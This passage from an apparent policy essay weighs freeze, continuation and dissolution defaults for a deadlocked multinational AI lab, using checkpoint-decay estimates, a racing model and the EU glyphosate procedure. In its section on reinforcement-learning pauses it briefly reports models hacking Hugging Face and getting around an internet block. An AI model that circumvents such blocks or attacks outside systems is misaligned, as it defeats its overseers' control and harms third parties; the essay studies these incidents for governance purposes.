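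A stored run is easier to secure than an active one, because during a freeze the lab can encrypt the checkpoint and store it offline. The lab could split the decryption key among the members, as in MacAskill's proposal, but members with enough parts of the key could then block a restart even after losing a vote.

Security can be a reason to stop. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Dario Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks would cost $276 million. But Anthropic had not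 yet started the run, so it had no half-trained model to store and could still change the whole design.

### How a stored run loses value

A checkpoint doesn't deteriorate, but researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. After a long enough freeze, the lab might do better to delete the checkpoint and start from scratch.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to the amount of training computation, F:

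C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

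Over six months, the factor is √6, or about 2.4, so a new run would need 41% of the original computation. The lab's run is 60% complete, so starting again after six months would take about as much computation as finishing the remaining 40%.

Suppose the whole run takes 100 days on 100,000 H100s and costs $658 million at the rental price of $2.74. The checkpoint is worth the difference between starting again and finishing:

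| Length of freeze | Cost of starting again | Cost of finishing | Value of the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $658 million | $263 million | $395 million |
| 1 month | $566 million | $263 million | $303 million |
| 3 months | $420 million | $263 million | $157 million |
| 6 months | $269 million | $263 million | $5 million |

The falling value steadily reduces the benefit the lab gets from the $395 million it has already spent, and is not an extra expense on top of the cost of idle chips. It also gives cautious members more power than the word "freeze" suggests, because blocking a restart for six months would have much the same effect as cancelling the run.

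A stopped run loses its value more slowly the closer it was to completion. At the same rate of progress, a run that was 20% complete would lose all its value in about six weeks, while one that was 90% complete would keep some value for 15 months.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, mainly because different groups of Meta's models gave different values of k. They also assumed that better methods help small and large runs equally, which may be wrong. An older estimate was a factor of three a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included the later stages of training and looked at the models that achieved the most with the least computation. It found a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025.

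| Yearly fall in computation needed | Computation for a new run after six months | When starting again costs the same as finishing (run 60% complete) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 58% | 10 months |
| Factor of 6 | 41% | 6 months |
| Factor of 16 | 25% | 4 months |
| Factor of 60 | 13% | 2.7 months |

Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that training methods matter a lot. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish made a similar point on social media, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

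McCandlish also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations of training computation, as 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Freezing that many chips for 30 days therefore wastes enough chip time to train a model of this size. The largest Claude models may have needed more, and Vladimir Nesov notes in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" leaves room for this.

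Progress may also have sped up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's November report on Anthropic as evidence that, because of AI, the company is already progressing at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If training methods also improved twice as fast, the yearly factor would rise from six to 36, and the half-finished run would lose its value in about three months instead of six.

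However, these calculations assume that the lab learns the new methods and can't use any of them in the old run. Neither assumption is entirely realistic. If the freeze stopped the lab's own research and rivals kept their discoveries secret, starting again would be no cheaper than before. Engineers could also apply some improvements, such as better data, to the remaining 40% of the old run, but a change to the model's basic structure would usually require a fresh start, which the members would have to approve separately.

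### Stopping reinforcement learning

Pretraining teaches a model mainly by having it predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on this later stage. A treaty that used pretraining loss to decide which runs to freeze would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds.

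Reinforcement learning runs are more complicated to restart because they use two groups of machines that work at different speeds. One group uses the current model to attempt tasks, and the other, the learners, uses the results to update the weights. Engineers have to coordinate the saved state of both groups, according to the survey of reinforcement learning systems. If they restored only the weights, the learners might use the same attempts twice or lose attempts that hadn't yet affected the model. One system, RobustRL, lets the machines that attempt tasks keep working while engineers repair the learners, which helps after a crash but would defeat the purpose of a freeze.

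Companies have nevertheless stopped this kind of training for weeks:

- **OpenAI, August 2026.** The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and it judged a new model to be a critical cybersecurity risk. The largest run it had planned remained on hold, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.
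- **Anthropic, summer 2026.** The company paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Axios reported on 1 September that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.
- **OpenAI, September 2026.** Experimental models got around an internet block, and the company suspended training for 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it resumed on 1 October with offline training environments.

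These pauses show that a lab can stop the most dangerous tasks and continue with the rest, though this is harder in pretraining, where all the data feeds into one run. They also show that training may change when it restarts. A model that practised on the live internet, for example, might learn different skills offline. New safeguards can also make training more expensive. After the August pause, OpenAI's monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what it had allocated to running the models it monitored. If a joint lab faced the same overhead, a two-week stop could raise its costs for the rest of the run.

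### Runs spread over several countries

Members of a joint lab might each want some of the chips on their own territory. Suppose the five members each host 20,000 chips, and all the chips work on the same run. To stop cleanly, every site has to save the same step. The sites also need a fast connection to move the checkpoint. Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about 19 minutes at 100 gigabits a second, but more than three hours at 10 gigabits a second.

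A disagreement could remove one site from the run. If E disconnected its chips, the others could load the latest checkpoint on the remaining 80,000, provided their software could handle a different number of chips. A run with 40 days left would then take 50 days to finish. But if each site had saved only its own part of the model, the others could not load E's part.

*All is Not Lost* (2025) tested a solution to a smaller version of this problem, in which the machines holding one section of a model fail and there is no checkpoint. The method recovered the section in about 30 seconds and needed little extra communication, so it suits slow connections. The model then needed more training steps than it would have if machines had duplicated each other's work, though each step was faster. The experiments simulated occasional failures, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a country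 permanently withdrew a fifth of the chips.

Keeping a full checkpoint at every site is the safest option technically but the riskiest politically, because any member with enough chips could resume the run without the others. If each site kept only a part, no member could resume alone, but any one of them could prevent a restart. Giving each site a full encrypted copy that could be unlocked only by at least four of the five members together would avoid both problems.

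## How competition from outside the lab bears on each default

Leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost the five-member lab a few hundred million dollars a month. A freeze could also use up its four-month lead over the outside rival, which the lab couldn't easily regain by spending more. Continuation and dissolution also affect the lead, and in each case the result depends on how the rival responds.

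### A model of racing teams

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to remove all risk). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

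c − s

wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with a capability of 1.4 and precautions of 0.8 scores 0.6. It loses to a less capable team that scores 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 by being less careful.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

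Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower could win by cutting its precautions to s₂, but such a win would be worth only s₂ to it, while the leader's win is worth (1 − e)s₁. It therefore has no reason to go below s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. The leader stays in front as long as its extra precautions, s₁ − s₂, don't exceed Δ. Together these conditions give

s₁ = Δ/e

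with a maximum of 1. The leader can afford more precautions if it is further ahead, and fewer if the teams hate losing to each other. In this equilibrium the more capable team still wins. The danger comes from the precautions it gives up to stay in front.

The number of teams and their knowledge of each other also matter. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

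| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the leader has less room for caution. Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting them would change the result. Lower enmity reduces the risk a lot. Halving it between two teams that know everything lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

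The model leaves out much that a joint lab's founders would care about. It has one race with one winner, and capabilities are fixed, so no team catches up, steals weights or learns anything from a test. The teams can't inspect each other or sign a treaty. Each team is also a single decision-maker, whereas a joint lab's precautions depend on votes and on its default. The model is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

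### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose full precautions would take the lab ten months of work that doesn't make its model more capable. A lead of four months is then a Δ of 0.4. If enmity is 1, the lab has time for four months of precautions, which leaves a 60% risk. This figure is useful for comparison, not as a forecast. If the members spend two months of a freeze arguing and test nothing, only two months of the lead remain and the risk rises to 80%. If they spend those two months on precautions they would have needed anyway, the risk stays at 60%.

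A careful lab can thus spend its lead on precautions, but a freeze spends it even if the lab takes none. How quickly that happens depends on the rival:

| What the rival does during the freeze | How long the four-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Keeps its present pace | 4 months |
| Copies methods that save it one month | 3 months |
| Works twice as fast | 2 months |
| Works half as fast | 8 months |
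| Steals the weights of the lab's best model | No time, apart from setting the model up |

A rival might well speed up during a freeze. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If a freeze stopped the lab's researchers from using the disputed model while the rival's researchers used theirs, the rival could catch up faster than its past record suggests. But a rival that had relied on copying the lab's published methods, or on training its models on the outputs of the lab's models, would have less to copy once the lab stopped.

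Continuation protects the lead only if the rival doesn't react. Suppose the lab and the rival each make one month's worth of progress a month. If the lab freezes for a month and the rival doesn't change its pace, the lead falls to three months. If the lab continues and the rival responds by working 25% faster, the rival is 3.75 months' worth of progress behind after a month, and can now cover that in

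3.75 ÷ 1.25 = 3 months

so the lead is the same as after the freeze. A rival might equally speed up during a freeze because it sees a chance to overtake. Continuation also has a weakness in its own terms, since a lead makes the world safer only if the lab eventually spends it on precautions, and a rule that keeps the run going doesn't require that.

Dissolution slows the members and turns them into competitors. If A left with 40,000 of the chips and a checkpoint, the last 40 days of the run would take it 100 days, shortening the lead by two months. Much depends on how the treaty divides the chips and weights. If B took a copy of the same checkpoint, A's advantage over B would be close to zero, and in the race model both would then take almost no precautions. That extreme result comes from the assumption that even the smallest advantage decides the race. Former allies might also mind less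 about losing to each other than to the outside rival. But if four members each started a project, the rival would face four competitors instead of one, and the model's table suggests that this is more dangerous.

Fear of the rival also affects the bargaining before any default applies. In the earlier two-bloc example, Go and Wait would each lose 10 points from dissolution, and they agreed on a three-month delay. If Go's members feared the rival more, so that Go would lose 14 points, the same formula gives a delay of 3 + (14 − 10)/2 = 5 months. Go has to accept a longer delay because it is more afraid of losing the race. If fear of the rival raised both blocs' losses equally, the delay would still be three months.

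### A monopoly, or no lead at all

The choice of default looks quite different if the lab has no rival, or if it is not in front:

| The lab's position | Freeze | Continuation | Dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Delays benefits but loses no lead | Wins no race, because there isn't one | Starts a race |
| Four-month lead | Affordable for some weeks if the lab uses them well | Keeps most of the lead unless the rival speeds up | Loses much of the lead and adds competitors |
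| No lead | Puts the lab further behind and doesn't stop the leader | Keeps up the pressure on the leader | Matters little at the frontier |

The case for a freeze is strongest when the lab has a monopoly, because stopping would then only cost money and delay benefits. The lab's members would have to be confident that the monopoly was real. The MAGIC plan would create a monopoly by banning advanced training everywhere else, but a secret project could make the lab's lead much shorter than its members believed.

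If a competitor already has a dangerous capability, a joint lab with no lead can't keep it out of the world by freezing. A freeze could still help by giving the leading developer more room to take precautions. Suppose a company is two months ahead of the joint lab, and every other developer is at least five months behind the company. If the joint lab freezes for a month, the company's lead over its nearest competitor grows from two months to three. In the race model, the company can then take 50% more precautions, although nothing forces it to. If another developer were only a week behind the joint lab, the freeze would add only a week to the company's lead, so the benefit would almost disappear.

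EFAI will probably start in this position. Its founders want Europe to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and its public computing allocation is modest, so a freeze would be more likely to prolong that reliance than to give up a lead.

### How long current leads are

Recent estimates of leads mostly compare the United States with China. In the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Dario Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

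Neither these figures nor a gap in scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, would show exactly how long a joint lab could stop. Such a gap measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. A lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. Suppose a rival's score today is what the lab's was three months ago. If the lab gained eight points in those months and the rival gains two points a month, the rival needs four months to reach the lab's present score, so the lab's lead is four months even though the gap is three.

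Public scores also leave out unreleased models, which may be much stronger than the ones a company has released. A follower can do well on familiar tests by training on a leader's outputs, even if it lacks the staff, chips or methods to go further.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must lead in, and by how much and for how long, for the lead to matter. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that a small advantage in models doesn't obviously produce military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. For a joint lab, a four-month lead in finding software flaws might be worth protecting even if a similar lead in writing reports is not.

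### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement described each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, a problem much like the one in the race model. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

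OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, apparently without an agreement between them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its August pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then used a staff meeting to discuss coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

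On 12 September, Amodei published his call to "pace the frontier". By this he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, but not a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
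3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. He notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

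*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three competing companies responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details still needed work. Altman also committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). None of these responses required a company to stop a particular training run.

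Amodei also argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. He estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, but wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Slowing down within democracies could therefore provide that much time only if something also slowed China, or if China agreed to slow down.

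The commitments have since become more specific. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to limit how fast AI could improve itself. One would require a longer version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for its own research. Amodei wants 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company may thus accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if its rivals must wait too. The wait would reduce a company's lead less than a freeze of the same length, because training could continue.

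On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

### Pauses that depend on the rival

If the rival stops as well, a freeze uses up none of the lead. A treaty could therefore make the freeze conditional, so that it lasts only while the rival's large training runs are also on hold. The main danger is that the rival secretly continues. The lab would then have

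lead left = present lead − (time to detect cheating × rival's speed)

A joint lab that freezes its work under an agreement with a rival risks the rival secretly continuing. If the rival kept its present pace and inspectors needed a month to notice, a lab with a four-month lead would still be three months ahead, but a lab with a two-week lead would have fallen behind. Leaders can therefore take this risk more easily, though a follower may dislike an agreement that keeps it in second place.

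The rival's motives determine how much checking the lab needs. If the rival fears a disaster more than defeat, it may mainly want assurance that the lab has stopped. If it would prefer to finish first while the lab waits, its promise to stop is worth little without inspections and penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that hostile states have accepted inspections before, as when the Americans and the Soviets opened missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987.

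Companies are already discussing what a matched limit could measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. This would give a joint lab an advantage over an ordinary freeze, because reaching the milestone would end the stop without another vote. The members would still have to agree that the lab had reached it.

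The measurement is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per piece, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and is eager to work on shared measures, but thinks a full set of rules would have to make up for several drawbacks of this measure.

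Publishing such figures also shows rivals how far a developer has progressed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki admitted this but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In the race model, knowing rivals' progress can increase the danger, but the model does not include treaties. Nobody could verify a matched pause without some of this information.

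A conditional freeze would create a new dispute inside the lab. A and B would have a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as cheating, since that would end the freeze, and C, D and E would have a reason to dismiss it. An independent inspectorate could decide whether cheating had occurred, or the treaty could name an observable trigger, such as the release of a model above a set score. Such a trigger is harder to dispute, but the rival would already have the model by the time it applied.

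### Slowing the rival or rewarding restraint

The lab's members could also try to lengthen the lead. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues note that new chips can be tracked because few companies make them. The treaty they propose would ban groups of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored buildings.

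Export controls are a less ambitious option, and Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it negotiates with China. They may slow a rival less than their supporters hope. In the formula that Tadepalli used for progress in AI software, halving the computing power for experiments reduces the rate of progress to

0.5^0.45 = 73%

of what it was, so a four-month lead would last about five and a half months. Controls could have a larger effect on training runs, which need more computing power at once. But they work slowly against a rival that already owns many chips, and they may increase enmity, which makes a race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

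Benefits for states that hold back could have the opposite effect. MacAskill would give them a share of his proposed lab, while Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctioning states that still refuse. In the race model, sharing the benefits reduces e because it makes losing less bad. If the lab has a four-month lead, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lets it take eight months' worth of precautions instead of four.

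A badly written freeze could interrupt these benefits. If outside states had given up their own training in return for access to the lab's models, a deadlock that blocked every new release would harm them even though they had no vote in the dispute. Some might restart their own projects. The lab could avoid this by guaranteeing them continued access to models it had already approved, or by compensating them for the delay.

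### Do rivals make a freeze futile?

One argument against a freeze is that it would be futile, because it stops only one lab and another would build the same dangerous technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among the critics who argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries without such qualms catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call for a slowdown would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

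The argument from competition is strongest against a freeze that lasts longer than the lab's lead. A lab that is four months ahead can stop for one month without being overtaken, unless its rival works more than four times as fast or steals the model. If the lab finds and fixes a fault in that month, the first model at the new level is safer than it would have been. An open-ended freeze could let a rival overtake, because the members may still disagree when the lead runs out.

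A second reply is that the rival's pace isn't fixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips, though he hasn't studied them in full. But if the lead is six months and chip controls take a year to have much effect, the controls have to be in place before the deadlock begins.

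Scher and colleagues accept much of the argument that halting is futile, but conclude that a halt should cover every country, because other developers would continue if only the cautious ones stopped. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist, and that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first.

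This disagreement is partly about which outcome would be worse. Members who mainly fear a foreign government with a more powerful but controllable AI will see each month of lost lead as a danger. Members who think nobody can yet control such a system have less reason to care who builds it first. Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. But even these members would gain nothing from a freeze that only let a less careful rival finish first, so they too would need the rival to stop.

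## The case for letting training continue

Members who fear a rival that won't stop have reason to want training to continue while they argue. A default of continuing allows this, but the founders still have to specify which parts of the lab's work it covers.

### What goes on and what waits

A narrow rule would let the lab finish a run that the members had already approved. A broad one would also let it start the next run in its plan, or put the finished model to use. The case for continuing is weaker for each of these later steps:

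| Step | What the members have approved | Reason to go on | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the current run | This run, up to a stated size | The chips are at work, and a stored run loses value | Tests may have revealed something new |
| Start the next planned run | Perhaps a series of runs, agreed years earlier | The chips may sit idle | No half-finished work is at risk, and the last run may have changed members' minds |
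| Deploy the finished model | Usually nothing yet | The benefits arrive sooner | The lab can't undo what the model does |

The approval should define "finishing" the run as a specific number of operations, because otherwise the managers could keep adding rounds of reinforcement learning. At the rate used earlier, 100 days of work on 100,000 H100s comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The five-member lab is 60% of the way through its run, so it has used about 2.1 × 10²⁶, and continuation would permit another 1.4 × 10²⁶. The approval should also bar the lab's programmers from using the half-trained model in their own work, since that would deploy it without a vote.

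### The model changes while the members argue

Letting training continue keeps the plan unchanged, which supporters may describe as leaving things as they are, but the model becomes more capable while the members argue.

The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. Going from 60% to 100% of the run multiplies the training computation by 1.67, so the model's capability score rises by

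0.168 × log 1.67 = 0.086

Finishing the run adds about as much capability as three and a half months of progress in training methods, which raised the best models' scores by 0.297 a year. This may be an underestimate, because the formula behind it describes finished models. A model stopped early misses the end of the run, when engineers make the adjustments to the weights smaller, which usually improves the model noticeably. Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability with relatively little computation.

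The remaining training takes 40 days. If the dispute lasts longer than that, the run will finish, so A and B can win by prolonging the discussion.

C, D and E could still have their tests, because engineers can copy a checkpoint and test it on other machines while training continues. But the results might not arrive in time. If the tests took 30 days, ten days of training would be left to cancel. If they took 60 days, they would finish 20 days after the run ended, and the results would apply to a weaker model than the one the lab had by then.

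### The argument from prior consent

None of the proposals for joint labs argues for continuation at length. The *Blueprint* comes closest, with its wish for leaders who have operational autonomy. A full version of the argument would probably have these steps:

1. The members approved the run before it began.
2. A minority shouldn't be able to hold the lab hostage.
3. Stopping has costs.
4. So an approved run should go on until the members agree to stop it.

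A supermajority can approve a run without every member's support. A and B have only 60% of the votes, so at least one other member must have voted with them to start the run. Suppose it was C, and C has since changed its mind because of the test results. D and E never voted for the run, and the coalition that approved it no longer exists. Continuing would then hold the lab to a decision it couldn't make today.

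Continuing despite a member's objections isn't necessarily wrong. Contracts often bind people who have changed their minds, and nobody could plan a 100-day run if the approval lapsed whenever one government had doubts. D and E also accepted the voting rules when they joined. But the need for stability is a stronger reason to overrule a member that regrets the expense than to overrule one that has seen new evidence of danger.

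The complaint about hostages is a fair criticism of a freeze, which lets members with 40% of the votes stop the run and demand something for restarting it. But continuation gives the same power to a different minority. If B, C, D and E all wanted to halt the run, they would have only 60% of the votes, so A could keep it going against all four. The problem is the two-thirds threshold, and letting a simple majority decide whether to halt would solve it better than either default.

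Like stopping, finishing the run has drawbacks. The last 40 days use chip time worth $263 million. If C, D and E are certain to block deployment, the lab will have spent this on a model it can't use, when it could have rented out the chips or trained something that everybody supported. The finished model would also be more attractive to thieves, and to a member thinking of leaving with a copy. Ministers may find it harder to leave a model unused once they have paid for it, even though the money is spent whether or not they use it.

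The argument is therefore strongest when a delay would be expensive and nothing has happened that the members hadn't considered. It does not support a deployment they have never approved.

### Abilities that nobody foresaw

It is harder to say whether members who approved a plan also approved abilities that nobody expected the model to have. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties addresses a similar problem. It lets a state leave or suspend a treaty because of changed circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. An unexpected ability might meet the first two conditions but would probably fail the third, because the members would still have the same duties to pay for the run and host the chips.

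The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly to another joint project. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended work in 1989 and later abandoned it because of fears about drinking water and wildlife. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a version on its own territory and diverted the river in 1992. In 1997 the court ruled that Hungary had no right to stop work and that Czechoslovakia had no right to put its own version into operation. It reasoned that new environmental knowledge wasn't completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already contained articles for adapting the project to it.

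The ruling suggests a joint lab's members shouldn't rely on general law to release them from an approval. They could instead write their expectations into the approval itself. Suppose the approved plan predicts that the finished model will succeed at 30 to 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If a checkpoint succeeds at 45%, the members are getting what they agreed to and the run continues. If it succeeds at 70%, the approval lapses and the managers need a new vote. This only works for abilities that somebody thought to test. The managers could also propose a range so wide that no result would fall outside it, so the members would have to agree on the range as well as the run.

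### What a deadlock leaves to the managers

Somebody has to run the lab while the members argue. The managers choose the data, the reinforcement learning tasks, the tools the model may use and when to test it. Deadlocked members may also be unable to agree to overrule the managers.

The political scientist George Tsebelis explains the mechanism in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. When there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart, fewer changes are acceptable to all of them. Officials and judges can then apply a policy in their own way without much risk that politicians will agree on a law to correct them.

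The same reasoning applies to a supermajority rule. Suppose the members disagree about how far the run should go before it stops for a long round of tests. E wants to stop at 65%, D at 70%, C at 75% and B at 90%, while A wants no stop until the run is complete. Each member prefers stopping points closer to its own choice. The managers choose a point, and the members can replace it only if enough of them prefer the same alternative.

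| Votes needed to overrule the managers | Points the managers can safely choose |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 90% only |
| Two-thirds | Anything from 75 to 100% |
| Unanimity | Anything from 65 to 100% |

With a two-thirds threshold, managers who choose 100% cannot be overruled, because the four members who want earlier tests have only 60% of the votes. If the managers choose 70%, A, B and C can overrule them with 75%. Managers who want to finish quickly will therefore delay the tests until the end, and more cautious managers could stop at 75% even if A and B object.

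Managers have some discretion under any default, but continuation gives them more because they have an active run to steer. The founders could limit this discretion by fixing the test schedule, data and tools in the approval, and by requiring a vote for any change that might make the run riskier. They should also permit the managers to continue without obliging them to. If managers had to keep going until two-thirds of the votes favoured stopping, they couldn't pause a run that alarmed them.

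### How the EU renewed glyphosate

The European Union has a rule that turns deadlock into permission of this kind. EU laws leave many details to the European Commission, such as which pesticides farmers may use, and *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out how member states control these decisions. The Commission submits a draft to a committee of national representatives, who usually vote by qualified majority. Approving or rejecting the draft this way takes at least 15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the EU's population (Gatti, 2023). The Commission must adopt a draft that the committee supports and normally must not adopt one that it rejects. If neither side gets a qualified majority, the committee is deadlocked and has given "no opinion".

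The Commission may generally adopt a draft after a deadlock, but not if more than half of the states oppose it or if it concerns taxation, financial services or the health or safety of people, animals or plants. In those cases, the Commission can turn to an appeal committee, where the states vote again under the same threshold. If they deadlock a second time, the Commission may adopt the draft even if it concerns health, such as a draft on a pesticide.

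This happened with the weedkiller glyphosate, whose approval was due to expire on 15 December 2023. On 13 October the states reached no qualified majority for or against a ten-year renewal, and on 16 November the appeal committee didn't reach one either. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) reports that Denmark, Spain, Poland and Sweden were among those in favour, while Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg were against. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium abstained. Those five have more than half of the EU's population, so their abstentions alone made a qualified majority impossible either way.

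The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, with conditions. The European Commission (2023) explained that it was "obliged to adopt a decision" before the old approval expired. But it wasn't obliged to renew, since the regulation allows the Commission to adopt a draft after a deadlock without requiring it to. On sensitive subjects such as food safety, the regulation's preamble also says the Commission should avoid, as far as possible, going against a predominant view in the appeal committee that a measure is inappropriate. The glyphosate votes don't seem to have shown such a view.

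Without a new decision, the approval would have expired, so the EU's rule is not quite continuation. Deadlock led to renewal because the rule passed the decision to a body that wanted to renew.

The procedure gave governments little reason to reach agreement. The Commission could expect to decide alone if no government changed its position, and it put the same proposal to both committees, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*. Governments that abstained could avoid some of the blame for either outcome. Anti-pesticide group PAN Europe's *No Qualified Majority for glyphosate renewal* (2023) welcomed the deadlock as a sign of growing concern, even though the deadlock left the decision to the Commission, which had proposed the renewal. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* describes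 how the Commission had already extended the approval by a year in 2022, after an earlier deadlock.

Other products have had similar histories. By 2017, member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a Commission draft authorising genetically modified food or feed. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, records that the appeal committee deadlocked on all 12 drafts it considered in 2018, and that the Commission adopted 11 of them. These figures exaggerate how often governments fail to agree, since drafts normally reach the appeal committee only after failing to win enough support in a first committee.

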